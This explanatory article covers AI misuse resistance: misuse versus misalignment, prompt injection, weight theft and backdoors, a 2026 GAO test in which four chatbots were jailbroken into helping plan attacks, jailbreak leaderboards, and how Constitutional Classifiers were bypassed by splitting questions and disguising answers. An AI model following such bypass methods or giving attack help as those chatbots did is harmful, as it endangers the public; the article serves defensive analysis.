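# Making AI resistant to harmful use when it does most economically important work

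## What it means for AI to resist harmful use

An AI system resists harmful use when people who try to do damage with it mostly fail. They may be its own users, such as someone asking a chatbot for help with a poison, or outsiders who have found a way to steer somebody else's system. Developers try to stop them with safeguards, which are measures meant to keep an AI system from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the model (the trained program at the system's core), such as training it to refuse, while others, such as filters and identity checks, are added around it. The field borrows from computer security, machine learning and public policy, and most of its results concern systems that assist people who still do most of the work themselves. It is harder to say what resistance would take once AI does most of the work in an economy, because AI would then have access to bank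 accounts, software and laboratories, and would perform so many tasks that even a very rare kind of failure would happen every day.

### AI that does most of the work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on safety planning by the leader of a research group at Anthropic, instead sets the threshold at AI that could serve as a "drop-in replacement" for humans in every job that people can do remotely, including AI research. Bowman's threshold requires AI only to match humans, not outperform them, but it covers all remote jobs rather than most economically valuable work, and it excludes physical labour.

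Both definitions describe what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone has given it that work. Harmful use depends at least as much on what work people have given AI. For example, a system that could run a payroll is of little use to a thief until a firm lets it run one.

By that standard the economy of late 2026 is at an early stage. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI in any business function, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share then rose to 24.6%, and was 24.2% in the survey that closed on 1 November, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The small dip means little, because the bureau changed the question's wording in between. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six surveys to early October,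 as Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Other measures are much higher; in an index built from corporate spending data at the company Ramp, more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). AI agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as browsers, email, code or payment systems, are spreading mainly in big companies. In a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Using AI is also very different from depending on it. *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four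 countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, whereas misalignment means that an AI system pursues harmful aims that no person gave it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the two by who the adversary is, which is a human in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The paper also separates out mistakes and structural risks. A mistake has no adversary, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented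 the harm.

Misuse and misalignment can occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle it out of its developer's computers. But the distinction matters because fixing misalignment need not prevent misuse. A system with no harmful aims of its own can still help a person who has them. Bowman grants that a developer with perfectly aligned models could simply tell them to be harmless, but thinks perfect alignment is unlikely. Bowman therefore wants external safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even from a system that is trying to cause it. Such safeguards would also work against human adversaries.

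Under the DeepMind definition, misuse is only what a user does against the developer's wishes, so harm that the developer itself orders doesn't count. The broader definition covers misuse by anyone, including developers, governments and company heads.

### Who turns AI to harm

The simplest way to misuse an AI is to ask it for help with something harmful. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a field, because once one person finds such a method, others can copy it. To find these weaknesses before criminals do, developers pay for red-teaming, in which people are authorised to try to defeat a system's safeguards. Developers can also limit risky capabilities to users whose identity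 and purpose they have checked, which is called trusted access.

An outsider can instead hijack someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows them against its owner's wishes. The owner is often the victim. Trusted access does not prevent this attack, because the agent's legitimate user would pass every check.

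People can also misuse AI by tampering with the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and whoever holds them can run it and change it. A thief who copies the weights avoids the developer's filters and account bans, and Bowman treats theft as a way of disabling the safeguards altogether. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights without stealing them. Whoever holds the weights can then remove the model's refusals through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Someone can also tamper with a model earlier by slipping material into its training data. This may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger, and the developer then releases the altered model without knowing it.

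The people in charge of an AI system can themselves order it to cause harm. A safeguard they control will not stop them for long, because they can switch it off. In human organisations, the clerks, soldiers and engineers who must carry out such orders have always been a partial check on them, because some refuse or tell outsiders. An AI workforce provides that check only if someone builds it in and the leadership cannot remove it.

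Finally, many agents may together cause harm that nobody wants, as when trading programs that each follow sensible rules drive a market down. This is strictly a structural risk rather than misuse, but it belongs with the others because an economy run by AI would contain many interacting agents, and someone who understood how they behave could trigger such a fall on purpose.

### Dual use and the price of refusing

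Harmful tasks mostly look the same as useful ones, so developers cannot simply remove the harmful abilities. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the attacker who wants to exploit it, and knowledge of toxins can be used for both medicine and murder. This is called dual use. The problem grows as AI takes over more work, because the systems that handle an economy's legitimate security testing, chemistry and payments must also turn away criminals. Shah and colleagues mention the radical remedy of making a model unlearn a dangerous capability, but report that this has remained technically elusive and may damage too many beneficial uses.

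*Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, helps decide what to restrict by describing a Misuse Chain, the series of steps a misuse must pass through before it causes harm. One of its examples is spear phishing, fraud by messages tailored to a particular victim. In a plausible chain, the fraudster gets access to a capable model, gathers facts about the target, has the model write the message, gets it past the mail filter, persuades the victim to act, and moves the money before the bank can stop the transfer. The AI developer controls only the steps that involve the model, but a mail provider or a bank can also break the chain without having to judge what anyone typed into a chatbot.

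Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which restricting a capability may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. They hold that restrictions are nonetheless warranted when other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. The options they list include limiting who may access a model and for what purposes, filtering its outputs, tracing an output to its user, and controlling the resources needed to build such models. They would also restrict some non-AI capabilities needed to cause a harm.

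The balance between user freedom and caution can change over time. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, favours giving users wide latitude. He says the company will err towards caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence comes in. He also expects periods when it must give up some of its users' empowerment for resilience, which leaves the company to judge when such a period has begun.

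### Small error rates at a large scale

Two calculations show why the size of an AI economy matters so much. Both are illustrations, with invented inputs.

Suppose that people make N independent attempts at some serious harm, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

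If each of a million independent attempts at misuse has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. To reduce that to 1%, the chance per attempt has to fall to about one in 100 million.

No single filter comes near such a figure, but p is the probability of completing the whole chain of steps. If four barriers each let through 1% of attempts and fail independently, together they would let through one in 100 million. This is the case for defence in depth, the practice of stacking safeguards of different kinds. If the trick that gets an attacker past the first barrier also works on the second, far more attempts will succeed than this calculation suggests.

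The attempts are also not independent. Criminals share methods, so one success raises the odds of the next. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses and can fail together, which makes failures rarer than the formula predicts but much larger. The formula also leaves out an advantage developers have, which is that a failed attempt can expose the attacker and lead to the loss of his account.

The other calculation concerns detection. A classifier is a model that labels text or activity as allowed or harmful. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Let AI agents perform a billion tasks a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and let the classifier catch 99% of the malicious ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both numbers look good. Here is what comes out each day:

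| | Malicious tasks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Let through | 10 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand points to a real case. If the system blocks everything the classifier flags, it stops a million legitimate tasks a day, which illustrates the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. If people review the flags instead, at five minutes each, the work requires more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. A second classifier with the same error rates, applied to the flagged tasks, would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 980 of the real cases, but this again depends on the two classifiers' errors being unrelated.

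Bowman asks for classifiers with extremely high recall (the share of harmful cases caught) and tolerable precision (the share of flags that are correct). Precision is the harder of the two to achieve at a billion tasks a day. He also expects developers will have to examine many conversations or actions at once, since some misuse shows up only as a pattern across several users.

### Why capability need not bring robustness

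Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended when someone searches for inputs that break it. General competence may not bring this robustness, and the best-known evidence comes from Go programs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI, describes how the lab's researchers trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The same exploit worked on two other strong programs.

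Go programs are built mainly to withstand an opponent, yet an adversary won some games against KataGo even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions a move, far more than superhuman play requires. More search made the attack harder. The attack can still work because training improves a program's average play, on the positions it tends to meet, while an attacker looks for the worst cases among positions the program almost never meets.

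In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues later tried further training against the attacks and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained adversary.

By early 2023, according to FAR.AI, one of the best defences for image recognition could guarantee a correct label for 77.8% of test images if an attacker made only minute changes to the pixels. With somewhat larger changes, still invisible to a person, the guarantee covered 54.6%. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 84%, a level undefended systems had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI calls this loss a robustness tax, and a firm in a competitive market has an obvious motive to avoid it.

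This evidence doesn't prove that capable systems must stay fragile. FAR.AI itself points out that greater capability often improves robustness, and that ordinary software has become much harder to break into over the years, even though flaws remain. Go programs are also narrow systems, and a model with broad knowledge might notice that something is odd. The evidence supports only the more limited claim that a high average score is no evidence about the worst case, which therefore needs separate testing.

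### What "cannot" could mean

A developer who claims that nobody can turn its AI to harm might mean that no input from anyone can lead to harm. Only a proof could support that claim, and a proof needs an exact definition of harm. The guarantees for images show the limits of such proofs, since they cover only pixel changes up to a certain size. Dual use makes a proof even harder, because whether a chemical recipe is harmful depends on what the buyer intends, which is not a property of the program.

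The developer might instead mean that harm is rare enough, in which case it should say how rare. Testing alone is unlikely to establish that number. To be 95% confident that attempts succeed less often than one time in 100 million, a tester would need about 300 million representative attempts with no successes. Red teams partly compensate for making fewer attempts by using advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. But Shah and colleagues concede that current methods measure how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, and that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

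Resisting harmful use might instead mean that any harm that does occur is survivable. FAR.AI, for example, counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophe. Attackers could then permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more in a trade. They could also divert most of an AI's resources for a while, provided they did no lasting damage and eventually ran out of tricks. In 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would meet this standard before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would meet it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would.

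Survival depends largely on people outside the AI laboratories. Altman argues that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone, and calls for defences that work against any pathogen and for using AI to secure critical infrastructure. Bowman reaches a similar conclusion, observing that the AI industry as a whole is very unlikely to keep such risks under control indefinitely. The argument is sound within its limits, but relying on outside defences would move part of the cost from the companies that sell AI to hospitals, banks and governments.

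It also suits some harms better than others. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and society already absorbs a good deal of fraud. An engineered epidemic can't be undone, so the tolerable p is tiny and most of the protection has to come from rarity. But once a dangerous model's weights are in circulation, the developer can no longer enforce rarity, and only the outside defences remain.

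## The US government test of four chatbots in 2026

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. They posed as ordinary users and asked for help planning attacks in the United States. All four chatbots eventually helped. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released on 18 November 2026, describes what the investigators obtained. The test covers misuse by a chatbot's own user.

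### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire requested the audit to learn how people could use commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO normally reviews government programmes, but for this audit it tested private products without the companies' knowledge.

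MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. GAO tested that spring's consumer models, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO labels the platforms A to D in its results without identifying them, and it withholds the prompts.

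The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these measures with what it calls common techniques. Some of these measures came too late to matter. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a malfunction. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that both platforms in the grid scenario removed information they had already given to the investigators.

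Each platform supplied enough information for a plan in less than 12 hours. All four proposed a method and a location, and three also proposed a time. In its report, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO acknowledges that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet. GAO is concerned that the platforms put together in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and that they could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

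Investigators checked whether the plans would work by doing their own research, visiting sites and interviewing experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says a bomb squad commander confirmed that the device described to him would detonate. Walsh also says the two bombing plans were free of hallucinations, meaning facts that a model has made up. That seems generous, because IBTimes UK reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and Homeland Security News Wire says the bombing plans were the ones that named exact dates. Other responses contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

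GAO nonetheless called the plans "largely viable". It did not test every instruction, and it changed some of its checks for safety reasons. It judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed.

### What the result supports

Anthropic objected that four tests are very few, and that nobody can compare platforms that faced different scenarios. GAO agreed on both points, according to MeriTalk. Four tests are too few to estimate failure rates with any precision. Even if each platform had only a 47% chance of failing over a 12-hour session, all four would still fail about one time in twenty. Each platform had just one trial, so there is almost no evidence of how often any single one fails.

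But a single case is enough to disprove the claim that the safeguards on these products stop a determined user, so the finding doesn't depend on a rate. In a letter to GAO quoted by CBS News, Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester could extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Under OpenAI's published rules, FedScoop reports, its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. A model following such a rule depends on what the user tells it, which may be false.

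The strongest objection to GAO's argument came from Anthropic, which pointed out that GAO never measured what the same investigators could have done with an ordinary search engine. The test therefore cannot show uplift, the amount a tool adds to what its user could do without it. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK. But GAO's own statement about weeks or months shrinking to hours is a claim about speed. That claim may well be true, but to test it, GAO would have had to give one group of people a chatbot and a similar group only web search, then have experts grade both sets of plans without knowing which group wrote them. GAO also notes that the time needed varies with the user's experience, so its 12 hours may partly reflect the skill of professional investigators.

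OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions to the plans from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. This objection has some merit, since MeriTalk says that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its methodology section and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. Combining sources makes the test realistic, because a real attacker would do the same, but it also makes it hard to say how much of a plan's viability came from the AI.

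All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it says generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI also told GAO that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. No one outside OpenAI has verified the results of the rerun.

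Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, replaying old prompts is an easy test to pass. The investigators wrote each request after seeing the previous answer. If Astra had refused one, they would have tried something else, whereas a replay continues with requests written for a different model. The defended Go programs likewise withstood old attacks but lost to new ones.

If the three responses that broke OpenAI's policy came from the 325 it reviewed, ChatGPT broke that policy less than 1% of the time, and GAO still got what it wanted. Either those three answers were enough, or answers that OpenAI considers acceptable supplied part of a usable plan. A safeguard that evaluates one answer at a time has difficulty with both cases. Walsh described a meeting in which one company's representatives noted that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to refusals and another third to benign answers.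 However, an attacker can keep asking. If each request for a missing piece of a plan had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of obtaining it.

An independent test that treats every model the same way is a better check on whether safeguards have improved. FAR.AI, the laboratory behind the attacks on Go programs, published one in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how it ran 1,500 combinations drawn from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques against a newer model from each of the same four companies. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

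| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |

So by summer, two of the companies could make a good case that their safeguards withstood well-known attacks, and the other two could not. This doesn't overturn GAO's result, even for the first two, because FAR.AI used attacks it calls basic and was looking for reusable methods, whereas GAO's investigators needed to succeed on only one topic over several hours of trying. Persistence seems to matter in still newer models. Using its tracker, the safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

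### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

GAO and the companies disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how serious a bypass is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed one in November 2026. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework covers only cyber misuse, so it could not be used to rate the plans for bombings and physical attacks on the grid in GAO's test. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*.

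The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to use it. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
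| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating between low and critical, but capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating. There is a maximum because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools does not make an attacker more dangerous, however easy it is to use. If criminals can already rent a service that floods a website with traffic until it fails, a chatbot that does this no better adds little. There is a minimum because a jailbreak that releases nearly everything a powerful model can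 do is serious even if it is narrow and hard to find, since one capable group may need it only once.

An invented example shows why adding up the scores would not be enough. Suppose a researcher with privileged access spends a large sum on finding a jailbreak. With it, a model can break into one company's email software as well as it could with no safeguards, and no other tool can do this. The method works on nothing else, but a novice could run it. It scores 3 for gain, 0 for scope, 3 for deployment and 0 for discovery, which makes 6 out of 12. If somebody then posts the method online, discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9. Two years later, free tools can do the same thing, so gain drops to 0 and the total returns to 6. The floor keeps the first rating from being too low and the ceiling keeps the last from being too high, because the jailbreak at first gives attackers something they cannot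 get elsewhere but later gives them nothing new.

A jailbreak that scores zero for gain can still be harmful, but developers should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings. Scores above zero don't last, because the tools used for comparison improve. Anthropic made the same point in an earlier draft scale of its own, using the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would gain an attacker nothing.

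The idea of measuring gain applies to GAO's test better than the scale does, because GAO's case depends on how much the chatbots added, which it did not measure. But physical attacks may need a different standard. Anthropic's draft, which uses another set of scores, gives the most weight to output that helps experts and less to output that helps only novices. That is reasonable for hacking, where experts can do the most damage. For bombings, help for novices should count for more, because one person who could not have managed an attack alone could carry it out with help.

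### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The article sets no minimum number of hours of attack that a model must withstand. In the United States, laws passed in California and New York require developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law will soon require outside auditors to evaluate their safety practices, according to WIRED. Congress has passed no specific safety requirements. GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products, but Hassan, who takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January,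 has announced that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. She has also called for stronger safeguards before release and for companies to report illegal activity to the police, and is considering mandatory testing. Companies have been expanding their own safety frameworks as legal deadlines approach. A testing requirement achieves little if the company also decides what counts as passing, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

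### When the assistant can also act

The chatbots in GAO's test produced only words and pictures. Anyone carrying out one of the plans would still have had to obtain materials, travel and do the work, and could have lost their nerve, made a mistake or aroused suspicion at any step. Walsh uses the example of a holiday to explain how agents differ from chatbots: a chatbot can plan the trip, while an agent could one day book it too. He told Cybernews that in cybersecurity, agents are already "doing the thing".

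In terms of the Misuse Chain, an agent takes over steps that the attacker used to perform himself. It may also correct errors in the plan without help. The wrong date and the bad maps were obstacles for anyone who trusted the chatbots' text, but an agent may catch such errors if it can check calendars and current maps. If AI agents handled selling as well as buying, there would also be fewer shop assistants and booking clerks to notice a strange order.

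Kumari's *Explained* recommends that companies limit what their agents can do and require human approval for sensitive actions. This common precaution protects a company when an outsider manipulates its agent, but it loses much of its value when the user is the attacker, because he will approve every purchase. The check then has to come from somebody he does not control, such as the AI developer, the seller or the bank.

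Those parties would at least have more evidence. A chatbot's developer sees questions, most of which have innocent explanations. An agent's developer also sees orders, payments and destinations, and a strange combination of them is less likely to have an innocent explanation. Late reactions also become more useful. Suspending an account after a chatbot has answered achieves little, because the user already has the plan. If an agent needs two weeks to order and book everything, suspending the account on the third day leaves most of the work undone, unless the attacker can give the rest to another company's agent.

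## Constitutional Classifiers: filters built to stop jailbreaks

To teach a model to refuse, people or other AI models write requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and developers fine-tune the model until it declines them. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests, but it doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge or add a rule that the model must check. An attacker therefore needs only a request that asks for the same thing but looks unlike the training examples.

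In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of attack that still work on models trained to refuse harmful requests. One fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying, and the other adds a string of characters found by automated search to weaken refusals. In the researchers' early experiments at Anthropic, refusals learned from ordinary text did not reliably carry over to computer code. They also tested a large set of chemical weapons jailbreaks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that relied on refusal training alone, and the attacks succeeded 86% of the time.

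Anthropic's response was to leave the model as it was and put separate classifiers around it.

### How the 2025 filter works

The method starts from a constitution, Anthropic's name for a written list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, making or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, or with evading the controls on their sale. The allowed list is much longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, medicines and household cleaners, as well as many subjects unrelated to chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, gives the example of a filter that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

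Besides protecting honest users, the allowed list improved robustness by over 40% in one comparison. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with the forbidden kind has to run at a lenient setting to keep refusals down, which lets more attacks through.

Anthropic then generates training examples from the list. A version of Claude trained to help with anything writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples from the rest by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless material from contractors, so that the classifier learns what normal use looks like. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and run the process again without collecting examples by hand.

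They use this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request. It also blocks attempts to set up a secret code between user and model, because an answer in code might get past the output classifier, which checks the answer without the request.

Chatbots display an answer as they write it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a check at the end would come too late. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

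Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to decide partway through. The researchers could train the score at every position towards that label, which is stable. Or they could train the highest score so far,

p = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the score after token t. The maximum is closer to how the filter works in practice, since one high score is enough to end the answer. But only the highest-scoring position then affects the training, which can make it unstable. Sharma and colleagues begin with the separate scores and shift gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

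A user may still learn something before the score crosses the threshold. To measure this, the researchers took about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut off the answers at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part a user would have seen was already harmful.

### Attacks on the 2025 versions

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to jailbreak it. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such bounty programmes, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

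The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report showed the classifiers being defeated on all ten questions. One seemed to, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A real attacker would still have obtained those tokens. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant got answers to six questions across all the reports they submitted.

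Willison was disappointed that the test looked only for a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports included answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, although the researchers think many high-scoring answers were long and vague rather than useful. They focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process.

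Suppose that every step of a process must succeed. A step works 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with partial ones. An attacker who gets full instructions for 60% of the steps and partial instructions for the rest, which is a generous reading of what the best participant achieved, has a 77% chance at each step:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Without the filter, the chance of finishing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With it, the chance is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. Over five steps, the chances are 77% without the filter and 27% with it. On these assumptions, the filter protects well against a long laboratory process but poorly against a short plan. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation treats steps as independent, whereas real attackers can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes.

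The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more lenient filter for chemical weapons that needed less computation, and tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks. The filter cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

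Chemists would have noticed the filter's false alarms more than other users. It wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5% in a more general test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

A 4.4% success rate on a fixed set of prompts still leaves room for persistent attackers, who can learn from their failures. In February 2025, Anthropic put a filtered model online for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had two advantages over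 real attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have responded to the attacks.

### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers exploited the use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking file and had the model reassemble them, so the input classifier did not detect the question. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. The output classifier had no access to the request that explained the disguise.

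These tricks also make the model less competent. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. A model that is wrong so often is little help in making a weapon. But the gap between the two scores suggests attackers could find other tricks that reduce competence less.

The January 2026 paper replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request as the answer is written. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in this design about half as often per attempt as in the earlier one. However, it cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to check the answers.

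### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computation needed, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger one, which either blocks or allows them. A false alarm at the first stage leads to another check instead of a refusal, so the researchers can set that stage to flag exchanges far more readily than a filter that blocks answers by itself.

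Two figures from the paper give the average cost. If running the larger classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the smaller one costs about a third of a unit. The smaller one runs on everything and passes on about 10%, so the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The two-stage design therefore uses about 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on every exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that compute because it runs on every exchange. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, partly because the researchers had also moved to newer models and made the software more efficient.

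In this arrangement, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. If the small classifier sends 99% of attacks to the larger one, which catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The researchers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their records.

They then replaced the small classifier with something almost free. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a very simple classifier that works from these numbers:

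p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are numbers fixed during training, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only one weighted sum. For a mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

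One odd token could set off such a simple detector, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training. Labels that apply to a whole exchange were again a problem. If two answers share the same innocent opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 50%, because half of those examples are labelled "harmful". The researchers instead give each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score before that score is converted to a probability. At their setting, a position scoring +3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The innocent opening can then keep its low score, while training heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

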